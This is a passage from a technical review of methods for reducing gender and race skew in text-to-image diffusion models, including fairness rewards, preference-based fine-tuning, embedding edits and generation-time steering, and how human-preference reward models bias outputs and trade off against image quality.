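| Rank | Current gender | Target | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | woman | woman | 0.99–1.00 |
| 5 | man | woman | 0.96 |
| 6 | man | woman | 0.89 |
| 7 | man | woman | 0.77 |
| 8 | man | woman | 0.60 |
| 9 | man | man | 0.60 |
| 10 | man | man | 0.77 |
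| 11–16 | man | man | 0.89–1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.8, training would turn the men ranked 5 and 6 into women and ignore the four uncertain pictures in the middle. A fixed target of eight women would be stricter, but even a perfectly balanced generator produces exactly eight in only 20 percent of such batches.

The same targets apply if all 16 pictures show men. GRPO can learn nothing in this case if the classifier is certain of its labels, but training with these targets would still use the classifier's gradient to make the six most feminine-looking men look more like women.

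Two more terms protect the rest of the picture. For every training picture, the original model generates a counterpart from the same starting noise. An image loss penalizes differences between the two, as measured by CLIP and by DINO, a network that learned to compare images without any text. A face loss keeps each generated face close to its nearest match in a collection of real photographs. The total is

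L = L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face,

where the two λ set the strength of each term. The image loss is strongest when the counterpart already belongs to the target group. It is weaker when the person has to change, and weakest on that person's face. A KL penalty makes no such distinction.

### Why the exact gradient explodes

The loss depends on the finished picture, but the network's weights affect every denoising step. A change at an early step alters the input to all the later ones. The exact gradient of the finished picture is therefore

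−Σₜ Aₜ · Bₜ · ∂ε⁽ᵗ⁾/∂θ,

where ε⁽ᵗ⁾ is the noise prediction at step t and θ stands for the weights. Aₜ is the step's direct influence on the finished picture, and Bₜ carries its indirect influence through the later steps.

Bₜ is a product with one factor for each later step, so it can grow exponentially. If each of 19 later steps enlarged a change by 50 percent, they would enlarge it about 2,200 times. The earliest steps would then dominate the gradient, and their contributions would vary wildly from one picture to the next. When Shen and colleagues tested the exact gradient on a simple task, learning a prompt that reproduces one fixed picture, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 updates.

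Their adjusted gradient removes both factors:

−Σₜ ∂ε⁽ᵗ⁾/∂θ.

The adjusted gradient treats the noisy picture at each step as fixed, ignoring its dependence on earlier steps, and gives every step equal weight. Removing Bₜ alone was enough to make the loss fall on the same task, and removing Aₜ as well made training more stable. The adjusted gradient is no longer the true slope of the loss, so the case for using it depends on experiments like this one.

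### Results on new occupations

Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They trained a small set of added weights in the text encoder, the part of the model that converts the prompt into numbers. The table compares the average pairwise gaps with those of four methods that change the prompt or edit the model's internal representations:

| Method | Gender gap, when correcting gender | Race gap, when correcting race |
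|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| debiasVL (removes group directions from the prompt's embedding) | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| UCE (edits the attention layers) | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Ethical Intervention (adds a fairness instruction to the prompt) | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Concept Algebra (removes group directions during denoising) | 0.47 | not tested |
| Alignment loss with adjusted gradient | 0.23 | 0.12 |

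Training on gender and race together lowered the gaps further, to 0.16 and 0.09.

All the training prompts followed one template, "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". The gains were smaller on 40 prompts from LAION captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." The gender gap fell from 0.60 to 0.32, and the race gap only from 0.39 to 0.30, so much of the reduction in the race gap depended on the wording of the prompt. The correction did carry over to pictures of three people, where the gender gap over all the faces fell from 0.42 to 0.16.

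Fairness training can reduce bias by training surprisingly few parameters. Shen and colleagues learned five artificial words, or soft tokens, and placed them before every prompt. This reduced the gender gap to 0.24, almost as much as training the text encoder did. Training the denoising network reduced it to 0.22, and training both networks together reduced it to 0.17. Shen and colleagues still recommend training the text encoder or the soft tokens, because training the denoising network damaged skin texture and made the model more likely to produce images that mislead the classifier. The success of five tokens suggests that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can already draw the people it underrepresents well and mainly needs a different prompt.

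### What direct gradients require

Training with a direct gradient requires a differentiable classifier, and the gradient has to pass from the classifier through the image decoder into the denoising steps. To fit this in memory, Shen and colleagues used half-precision numbers and a sampler with about 20 steps, and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them.

Policy gradient training handles one denoising step at a time, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through the whole denoising process. It doesn't need gradients from the reward model either, so the reward can come from a commercial model whose weights are hidden. However, it gets far less information from each picture. A reward of −2 indicates that a picture belongs to an overrepresented group, but not which pixels led to that classification.

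It is still unclear which approach reduces skew more for the same amount of computation, because the main experiments with fairness rewards do not include the alignment loss.

### Preferring one set of pictures to another

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor a policy gradient. It trains on pairs of pictures in which people preferred one to the other. Compared with the original model, the trained model is more likely to produce the preferred picture and less likely to produce the other. Because a skew is a property of a set of pictures rather than any single picture, *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) uses preferences between whole sets.

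Li and colleagues' method needs a balanced set of pictures as its preferred examples, but SDXL hardly ever produces one. It generated 6 women in 100 pictures of doctors and none in 100 pictures of engineers. Li and colleagues therefore generate the preferred set from prompts that name a group, such as "Asian male engineer", and the rejected set from the neutral prompt. During training, both sets use the neutral prompt as their caption. A face detector and a classifier remove pictures in which the person's group is wrong or unclear, such as those of astronauts in helmets.

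For a preferred set Xʷ and a rejected set Xˡ, training raises

log σ( β · log[π(Xʷ)/π₀(Xʷ)] − β · log[π(Xˡ)/π₀(Xˡ)] ),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities under the fine-tuned and the original model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The pictures in a set are independent, so the logarithm of the set's probability is a sum over its pictures. Li and colleagues use this to derive a simpler objective that handles one picture and one denoising step at a time. Each picture from a preferred set becomes more likely, and each picture from a rejected set less likely.

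The balance comes from how often each group appears in the preferred and rejected sets. If 50 of 100 preferred pictures of doctors show women, and 6 of 100 rejected ones do, training raises the likelihood of pictures of women 50 times and lowers it 6 times. For pictures of men, it raises the likelihood 50 times and lowers it 94 times.

The rejected pictures come from the original model, so the data stay the same even after training has corrected the skew. The final balance between groups therefore depends on β and the length of training. In the paper's tests, a higher β gave better pictures but left more skew. By contrast, a fairness reward computed on the current model's pictures starts to discourage pictures of a group as soon as that group becomes too common.

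Li and colleagues trained SDXL on 300 neutral prompts and generated 100 pictures for each of 100 new ones. Training took 750 updates on four graphics cards. They measured skew with a version of the parity distance that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its top label:

| Model | Gender | Race | Match to prompt (CLIP, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, original | 0.417 | 0.666 | 28.2 |
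| CADS (no training) | 0.334 | 0.641 | 26.3 |
| Dynamic-CFG (no training) | 0.307 | 0.552 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred sets | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.3 |
| PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 28.2 |

For gender, the improvement is equivalent to going from a 79/21 split to 63/37. CADS and Dynamic-CFG increase variety in general but have only a small effect on race, so more varied pictures do not necessarily show a more even mix of people.

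PopAlign and ordinary fine-tuning learned from the same balanced pictures, but only PopAlign preserved how closely the model's pictures matched their prompts. A toy experiment in the paper suggests why. The original distribution had three peaks, and the training data covered only two of them. Both methods balanced those two, but ordinary fine-tuning erased the third, while PopAlign preserved it. For an image generator, the third peak could represent pictures of trees or buildings. When prompts named a group, PopAlign's pictures showed the requested gender and race 98.0 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent for the original model.

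### Training on balanced pictures

Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced pictures is still attractive because it needs no reward or new algorithm. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) tried it at Runway, which makes image and video generators, in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*. They combined 57 ethnicities, 170 professions, three age groups and several other details into about 89,000 prompts, roughly half of them describing women. They then generated one picture per prompt with SDXL and fine-tuned both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on these pictures.

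The team trained each model twice, with captions that kept the words for ethnicity and gender and with captions that left them out. The test used 340 neutral prompts with ten pictures each:

| Model | Light / medium / dark skin (%) | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 81 / 2 / 18 | 31 |
| Captions with group words | 57 / 12 / 32 | 47 |
| Captions without group words | 61 / 21 / 18 | 61 |
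| SDXL, original | 91 / 1 / 8 | 32 |
| Captions with group words | 85 / 2 / 14 | 31 |
| Captions without group words | 74 / 14 / 12 | 38 |

The paper's headline improvement of 150 percent for skin tone is for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the ratio of dark-skinned to light-skinned people rose from 0.22 to 0.55. SDXL changed much less, and it is unclear why leaving out the group words helped one model more than the other. The version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that generated 61 percent women also shows a weakness of fixed data, because the model overshot the even split in its training set and nothing in the procedure could detect this.

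The composition of the training data still strongly affects the results. When Esposito and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 36,000 pictures spread evenly over the three skin tones, its output was 39 percent light, 26 percent medium and 34 percent dark skin. When they used only pictures of dark-skinned people, 81 percent of the output had dark skin. These figures are approximate, because the labeling program agreed with human labels for skin tone only 63.4 percent of the time. They also pool all 340 prompts, so opposite skews in different prompts can cancel out.

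### Editing the prompt's embedding

If five learned tokens can correct most of a gender skew, it may be enough to edit the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning. FairImagen, by Fu and colleagues, starts with example prompts that name a group, such as "an Asian man holding a phone". It then looks for a projection P, a way of compressing the embeddings, that makes

Tr(PᵀΣP) − λ‖BP‖²

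as large as possible. The first term measures how much of the variation between prompts survives, with Σ as the covariance of their embeddings. The second penalizes what still separates the groups, because each row of B represents one group's typical embedding. After the projection, FairImagen adds random noise along the directions that separate the groups, because otherwise many of the people look androgynous.

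On 100 occupations, FairImagen raised the Fairness Score of a Stable Diffusion 3 model from 0.167 to 0.560 for gender and from 0.193 to 0.389 for race. It beat the other embedding edits, but Fu and colleagues got higher scores, 0.732 and 0.444, with a much simpler baseline that wrote the groups into the prompts in equal numbers. Even these scores are well below 1, so either the model ignored some of the group words or the classifier misread some of the faces. FairImagen does have one advantage over the rewritten prompts, in that it left pictures for "a middle ages blacksmith" mostly male while they added women.

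Embedding edits do not carry over reliably to other models. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested several on scenes with two to four people. They measured skew from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (only one group). One of the edits, FairImagen, reduced the race skew of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 0.62 to 0.39 but barely changed that of FLUX.1-dev, from 0.75 to 0.74.

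Another edit, Embedding Arithmetic, adds the average difference between the embeddings of prompts with and without a group word. It nearly eliminated the race skew on both models and added almost no time. But it pushes everyone in a picture toward the same group, so people in the same picture became more alike. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön avoid this by locating each person during denoising and steering each one separately. With three people, this takes 14.6 seconds per picture instead of 7.8. Their method also changes people whose gender the user specified, as in "four male doctors".

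### Steering during generation

The starting noise also influences who appears in a picture. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* that further training is expensive and can harm a model's general abilities. They found that the starting noises that lead to underrepresented groups cluster together rather than being scattered randomly. This would explain why a model can draw a group well but rarely does. Their method, weak guidance, nudges the noise toward those clusters in a way meant to preserve the prompt's meaning.

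*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) describes Text Embedding Steering, which adjusts the text embedding separately for each picture. The model first makes a quick preview from every starting noise. CLIP ranks the previews from most male to most female, and the program assigns half the pictures to each gender. During the first half of denoising, the program repeatedly estimates the finished picture, compares the estimate with descriptions such as "a female person", and changes the embedding to bring the picture closer to its assigned group. The adjustments also keep the picture close to the profession in the prompt and the embedding close to its original value.

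On six professions, this reduced the gender gap of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.26 and the race gap from 0.63 to 0.15. The adjustment had to be repeated, because a single early change to the embedding barely changed the gender gap. The effect on image quality depended on the prompt. FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from a set of real ones, improved from 259 to 226 with the main template but worsened from 275 to 304 with "a photo of a [profession]".

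The main drawback is speed. Generating a picture takes 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2, and uses almost three times as much memory. Onoda and colleagues needed 19 to 23 GPU-hours for one run of reward training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which equals the extra time for roughly 2,000 to 2,400 pictures. The comparison is rough because the models and graphics cards differ, but a popular service would generate that many pictures very quickly.

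### Comparisons on the same model

A few studies test fine-tuning and steering side by side. d'Audiffret and colleagues compare their own method, Debias Anything, with results that earlier papers reported for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the distance between the actual and the target shares:

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Fine-tuning with the alignment loss | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
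| DiffLens (edits features inside the network) | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Debias Anything (steers a batch toward quotas) | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the gender skew and greatly reduced the race skew. It had no effect on the age skew, presumably because the training did not target it. The fine-tuned model's FID was 161.5, compared with 120.1 for the original model and less than that for the other two methods. DiffLens matched fine-tuning on gender without changing the generator's weights, but it needs labeled pictures to find the right features.

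Kim, Kim and Baik report a less favorable result for fine-tuning. In their test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the alignment loss left a gender gap of 0.38 and a race gap of 0.20, while Text Embedding Steering left 0.09 and 0.14. However, the baseline scores for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a different prompt, so at least one set is probably mislabeled. The distance of 0.050 in the previous table corresponds to a gender gap of only about 0.07, so results for a single method can depend heavily on the test.

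Neither comparison includes reinforcement learning. The best direct evidence for it is still the test by Chen and colleagues. Fair-GRPO beat ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that edit or steer the model, but the same classifier supplied both the reward and the test scores. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön wanted to compare their method with DisCo, which uses reinforcement learning to make the people in a group look different from each other, but DisCo's code was not public.

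Rewriting the prompt is the obvious first step for someone who cannot change a model's weights. It adds almost no computation, and it outperformed FairImagen in FairImagen's own tests. However, the program must first recognize that a prompt doesn't specify a demographic group, and Shen and colleagues point out that methods relying on a list of known occupations fail on those not listed. Steering makes sense for small batches, or when the target changes between requests.

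Changing the weights is more practical for a model that many people will use or download, because generating each picture then takes no extra computation. If a suitable classifier is available, the alignment loss and PopAlign can change them without reinforcement learning, and they work better when groups are missing. Reward training is most useful when the score comes from a program without a gradient, or when the training signal has to adapt as the model's output changes. The methods could also be combined by first training on balanced pictures to introduce the missing groups, then using a fairness reward to adjust their shares, but none of these studies tested that combination.

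## What does training on human preferences do to these biases?

Developers often fine-tune image generators to produce pictures that people like better. Most of the open-weight models on LMArena's text-to-image leaderboard have been trained this way, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). The reward usually comes from a preference reward model, which predicts how much people would like a picture. Its score is supposed to measure quality, but recent audits have found that it also depends on who is in the picture. The groups that benefit differ between audits and between reward models.

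### From choices to scores

ImageReward was one of the first of these models. To build it, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, started with prompts from real users, each with four to nine generated pictures. Annotators rated every picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures for each prompt. The rankings gave 136,892 pairs of a better and a worse picture. The team trained a network f on these pairs by lowering

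loss = −log σ( f(prompt, better picture) − f(prompt, worse picture) ),

where σ is the squeezing function from PopAlign's objective. On new prompts, ImageReward chose the same picture as the annotators 65 percent of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) also learn from human choices, but both start from CLIP. PickScore's data come from a web app where anonymous users write a prompt and choose the picture they prefer. HPSv2 learned from 798,000 choices over 433,760 pairs of pictures, according to *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025).

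The network learns whatever helps to predict the raters' choices, because nothing in the loss defines quality. If raters compare equally good pictures of a man and a woman and choose the man's with probability a, the loss is lowest when the man's picture scores log[a/(1 − a)] higher than the woman's. If they choose the man's picture 55 percent of the time, the gap is 0.20.

Training can magnify this small gap, which acts as a fixed bonus for images of men. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.20 multiplies the odds of generating a man by about 7.4, so a prompt that used to produce equal shares of men and women would produce 88 percent men.

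### Attractive faces score higher

Raters can introduce a demographic skew without having a view on demographics. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The researchers compared only the two real faces in each set, so image fidelity should have been about the same. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. They did this whether they were ranking by image quality or by aesthetic preference, but the effect was stronger for aesthetic preference.

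The team then edited 100 faces along 40 attributes and scored the results. Making a face more "attractive", as the dataset's labels define it, correlated with the HPSv2.1 score at 0.68 and with PickScore at 0.64, the highest of any attribute for both. Making it younger correlated with PickScore at 0.56. For ImageReward, the correlation with attractiveness was only 0.30. This may be because ImageReward's annotators were told to judge alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, whereas PickScore's users clicked on the picture they preferred.

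When Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the human-preference model HPSv2.1, and a small face generator on a similar model, PickScore, the generated faces became noticeably younger and more female. The reward can also override the prompt. When they optimized pictures from the generator PixArt-α for HPSv2.1, using the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

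One correction subtracts the part of the score that attractiveness predicts. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the score from HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, from 0.33 to 0.09. A similar correction might work for gender or skin tone, but it would depend on a classifier to measure them.

Scores for visual appeal can also skew the data before any fine-tuning. LAION selected training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion using its Aesthetics Predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.2 billion of the selected pictures. Among those rated 6.5 or higher, captions mention women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. The predictor learned mainly from the ratings of English-speaking photographers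 and Western AI enthusiasts. The study is less informative about race, because captions rarely mention that someone is White.

### Optimizing the starting noise

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested whether raising a picture's reward changes the person in it. They used ReNO, which adjusts only the starting noise, not the generator's weights. At each of 100 steps, ReNO calculates a small change to the noise that would raise the reward, then applies it. The three generators they tested need only one denoising step.

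The prompts were neutral descriptions of people in 15 occupations, such as a doctor working in a hospital. Generators rarely produce a diverse mix for such prompts, so the team first searched for starting noise that produced an image of a person of a particular race and gender. They then optimized that noise for each reward, using the same neutral prompt. They classified the person before and after optimization by using CLIP to compare the image with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

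After images were optimized for HPS, 89.2 percent of those that had not shown a White person did. The figure was 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP score. The great majority of people who were White at the start stayed White. Optimizing for ImageReward also changed more than 39 percent of the women into men.

These percentages may overstate the effect of the rewards. The search had pushed each generator away from its usual output, so further changes to the noise could have moved the picture back toward a White default. But when the team optimized the noise to lower the reward instead, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. This suggests that raising the reward contributes to the shift, though the generator's own skew may also contribute.

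A separate test measured sexualized content. Its prompts did specify gender, and some also specified race or an everyday activity such as eating a pizza. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, on average by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A fairness reward that only counts men and women would miss this difference in how the pictures portray them.

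Abdel Magid and colleagues did not retrain any generator, so their results show which way a reward pushes a single picture, but not how far fine-tuning with a KL penalty would change a model's output.

### Scores for matched pictures

The same paper also scored existing pictures, without optimization, from three collections of matched pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward scored pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described someone negatively, for example as "dishonest". This could explain why optimization so often made people White.

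The gaps between men and women were largest for occupations and followed US employment statistics, with each gender tending to score higher for jobs in which it is the majority. Men also scored higher for many majority-female occupations, but women did not score higher for any majority-male ones. The gaps were smaller in pictures that included context such as uniforms and workplaces.

A preference reward that follows employment statistics gives a bonus to the group already in the majority, which is the opposite of what correcting the bias requires.

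Matched pictures can still differ in details such as earrings or the background. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only the lightness of the skin within a picture. On 210 real faces, PickScore and the LAION predictor gave their highest scores to pictures at or near the original, and lower scores when the skin was made lighter or darker. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the two scorers seem to penalize the alteration itself rather than a particular skin tone.

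On faces generated by SDXL, however, the LAION predictor clearly favored darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions of a generated face darkened the skin by about one level on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale, but the same selection had no measurable effect on real faces. Xu concludes that synthetic pictures are a poor guide to bias toward real people, but does not claim to refute the findings of Abdel Magid and colleagues, because race involves more than skin lightness. The synthetic results may matter more for training a generator, since the reward model scores generated pictures. A quirk in how SDXL renders skin could shift the mix of skin tones it produces, even if the reward model scores real photographs evenly.

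### Retraining a video generator

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a video model using reward models trained on human preferences, and looked for skews in the preferences, the reward models and the fine-tuned model.

The human choices come from pairs of pictures, one showing a man and the other a woman, grouped by what the person is doing. In HPSv2's dataset, raters chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's dataset, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence of a general preference. If either gender were equally likely to be favored for each activity, a split at least as uneven as 11 of 18 would occur about half the time.

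To test the reward models, the team generated pictures of men and women doing 42 activities and used the models to score each picture against a prompt that didn't specify gender. They then fine-tuned a video model on each reward model. The table shows the gap in average score between men and women, in standard deviations, and the makeup of the resulting videos. The last two rows show reward models the team trained to favor one gender.

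| Reward model | Score gap (positive favors men) | Men in videos (%) | White people in videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original video model) | – | 90 | 89 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96 | 87 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61 | 93 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69 | 88 |
| Trained to favor men | +1.53 | 98 | not given |
| Trained to favor women | −0.74 | 65 | not given |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's bias scores. For gender, the prompts specified an ethnicity, and the figures are averages over seven ethnicities. For ethnicity, the prompts specified neither gender nor ethnicity.

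Preference training can therefore reduce a skew as well as increase it. Training on HPSv2.0 raised the share of men in images from a model that already generated mostly men, while training on HPSv2.1 or PickScore brought the images much closer to balance. The direction of each change matches the reward model's score gap, but the size does not. HPSv2.1's gap is small and not significantly different from that of CLIP, the model it was built on, yet it reduced the share of men more than the reward model trained to favor women did. Its preference for attractive faces might be part of the reason, since Mannering and colleagues also found that training on HPSv2.1 made faces more female.

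Cai and colleagues distinguish seven ethnic groups and define a group's score as its share minus one seventh. Some of the printed scores are below −1/7, which is impossible under that definition. The shares add up to 100 percent only if the score subtracts an equal share among the groups that actually appeared, so the table uses that interpretation. After training on HPSv2.1, the score for White people fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which the paper treats as an improvement, but their share rose from 89 to 93 percent. The score fell because only two groups appeared in the videos instead of four.

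The audits also reached different results for HPS. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked White people highest, but Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scored them slightly below average. The audits used different pictures and prompts, so a reward model's bias may depend on which ones it is given.

Training with the same reward model can be followed by opposite changes. T2V-Turbo, an existing video model, was fine-tuned with HPSv2.1 and two models that compare videos with text. Its share of men was about 92 percent, up from 88 percent in its base model. There is less evidence from retraining image generators, but Pinterest's team found that training on ImageReward worsened the balance of skin tones.

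### Putting fairness into the preference data

The reward models in the last two rows of the table suggest a second way to reward fairness, which is to change the preferences that a reward model learns from instead of counting groups in the generated pictures. Cai and colleagues assembled 2.94 million pairs of images, each showing a man in one image and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing in the other, with a prompt that mentions only "a person". The woman is always the preferred choice in one version of the dataset, and the man is in the other. The team added 537,660 other pairs from HPSv2's dataset and fine-tuned CLIP on each version.

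Training with the reward model that favors women reduced the share of men in the videos from 90 to 65 percent. This reward model can score each picture separately and provides a gradient, so training doesn't need a set of pictures for each prompt or a separate gender classifier. It can also learn ordinary judgments of quality.

The drawback of training on human preferences is that it acts like a fixed bonus for women. On average, it multiplied the odds that an image showed a woman by nearly five, which would turn an even split between men and women into about 83 percent women.

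Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the video model's existing skew. Under the KL formula, a reward with no gender gap would leave the odds unchanged, so it would preserve the skew without increasing it. Cai and colleagues suggest adjusting the proportion of pairs that favor each gender until the output is balanced. That would change the size of the bonus, but a single proportion could not balance both mostly male and mostly female occupations.

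### Offsetting two skews at once

When developers combine a fairness reward with a preference reward, the fairness reward may have to offset both the skew from web data and the one from human choices. If a preference model scores men higher by g, equal shares require

bonus for women = β · ln[(1 − q)/q] + g,

where q is the original share of women. For engineers at 10 percent women, with β = 0.1, the web skew requires a bonus of 0.22. If raters chose men 55 percent of the time, g adds another 0.20 and nearly doubles the total. Reducing β to 0.01 shrinks the first term to 0.02, but g stays the same. With a weak KL penalty, most of the fairness reward therefore goes toward offsetting the preference model.

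A reward based on the current mix of pictures adjusts to both skews, but it can still stop short of balance. Fair-GRPO's reward for gender, for example, fades to zero as the shares become equal, while the preference model's bonus for men remains. Without a KL penalty, the two balance out when

2w · ln[(1 − q)/q] = g,

where q is now the current share of women and w is the weight of the fairness reward. With g = 0.20 and w = 1, training would settle at about 47.5 percent women. With w = 0.1, it would settle at about 27 percent, even if the original model had produced equal shares.

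## What does a fairness reward cost in image quality and variety?

A fairness reward depends only on which group the person in each picture appears to belong to, so training can raise the reward even if the pictures become less appealing or more alike. The model could also follow prompts less closely, or its pictures could become less balanced on some other attribute.

### Pinterest's separate and joint rewards

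Pinterest's 2024 experiments measured the cost in quality directly. Besides the model trained for skin-tone balance, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on ImageReward, the human-preference score. Another used a composition reward, which rises when an object detector recognizes both objects in prompts such as "an apple next to an avocado". A fourth model trained on all three rewards. The team then ran every model through all three tests:

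| Training reward | ImageReward (higher is better) | Composition (higher is better) | Parity distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 2) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Human preference | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Composition | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training for skin tone alone lowered ImageReward by 0.180, about a third as much as training on ImageReward itself raised it. Part of this drop could come from bias in the scorer, since Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward gives higher scores to pictures of White people. But the composition score also fell by about a fifth, and skin tone can hardly explain that drop because the prompts for that score describe pairs of everyday objects.

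Conversely, training for human preference alone reduced fairness. It increased the parity distance by 0.092, slightly more than skin-tone training reduced it. In a set of 16 pictures, that is roughly the difference between a 12/2/1/1 split and a 13/1/1/1 split. Zhang and colleagues compare both effects to the "alignment tax" in language models, where training for one goal makes a model worse at others.

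Joint training avoided most of this. In each round, the model generated pictures for each task's prompts, and the program scored them only with that task's reward. The benefits still carried over between tasks. In the paper's examples, the joint model's portraits of people at work look better than those from the model trained only for skin tone.

According to the paper, the joint model achieves more than 80 percent of the performance of the three specialized models. That figure compares raw scores, so it includes performance the original model already had. By the same calculation, the original model achieves 84 percent of the specialist's skin-tone balance without any additional training. The joint model kept 84 percent of the specialists' gain over the original model in preference, 66 percent in composition and 77 percent in balance. The shortfall in balance is only 0.020, a little under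 two standard errors if the parity distance varies by chance as estimated earlier.

The joint model was trained on ImageReward, so its high ImageReward score doesn't prove that its images are good. On prompts from real users, a competing method called ReFL scored 1.290 on ImageReward, compared with 0.845 for Pinterest's preference-trained model. But human raters preferred Pinterest's images, and ReFL's had too much fine detail and visible noise.

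### Smaller losses in 2026

The two methods from 2026 that reward each picture separately report almost no loss of quality. Onoda and colleagues measured it on the same 200 occupation prompts that they used to test racial balance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Method | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.784 | 5.42 | 0.222 |
| Each picture scored alone (k = 1) | 0.769 | 5.28 | 0.218 |
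| Count-based reward | 0.784 | 5.43 | 0.222 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.793 | 5.56 | 0.225 |
| FairImagen (no training) | 0.731 | 5.42 | 0.152 |
| Weak guidance (no training) | 0.733 | 5.51 | 0.156 |

MultiMaxPO scored slightly above the original model on all three measures. On FLUX.1-dev, its PickScore was within 0.002 of the original's. The two training-free methods scored much lower, especially on how well the pictures match the prompt. However, Onoda and colleagues chose the settings that gave these methods their highest Fairness Scores, and milder settings might have lowered the other scores less.

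Chen and colleagues report similar results for Fair-GRPO. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore fell from 0.2122 to 0.2118 (the two papers scale PickScore differently) and the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.76. Ordinary fine-tuning on labeled face pictures lowered the aesthetic score to 5.34.

They also conclude that fairness training consistently improves the match between picture and prompt, citing a rise in CLIP score from 0.2122 to 0.2317. But 0.2122 is the original model's PickScore. Its CLIP score in their tables is 0.2288, so the gain is only about 0.003, and training with the gender reward alone lowered the score to 0.2253.

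The improvement in FID, from 143 to 135, is also hard to interpret. The real pictures used for comparison come from face collections that the team assembled to be demographically balanced, so a model could improve its FID by generating a more even mix of people without making any of them look more realistic.

Several differences could explain why these methods lost less quality than Pinterest's. Both train only a small set of added weights, while Pinterest appears to have updated the whole network. MultiMaxPO also trained on about 92,000 pictures, whereas a Pinterest run of 1,000 rounds would use about two million, giving the model far more opportunity to drift. Both methods also use a KL penalty, which Pinterest did not, but this probably isn't the main reason, because when Onoda and colleagues removed the penalty in a single run, PickScore stayed at 0.793 and racial balance improved slightly.

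Image quality also depends on how a method assigns credit. The three reinforcement learning methods in the table share the same penalty, added weights, prompts and number of pictures, yet scoring each picture alone lowered all three quality measures. In one run of each method, the share of pictures without a detectable face rose from 4 to 11 percent with pictures scored alone, and fell to 1 percent with MultiMaxPO. A reward with little usable information still changes the network at every update, and many of those changes may damage it. Pinterest's shared reward is mostly noise for any single picture, so it could have caused the same problem.

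The tests also differ. Pinterest measured ImageReward on general prompts, many of them unrelated to portraits. The 2026 papers mostly measured quality on portraits much like those used in training, where a loss of general ability would be hard to see. Neither paper asked people to judge the pictures.

### How rewards reduce variety

Reward training often makes a model's images for the same prompt more alike, a problem called diversity collapse. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two causes.

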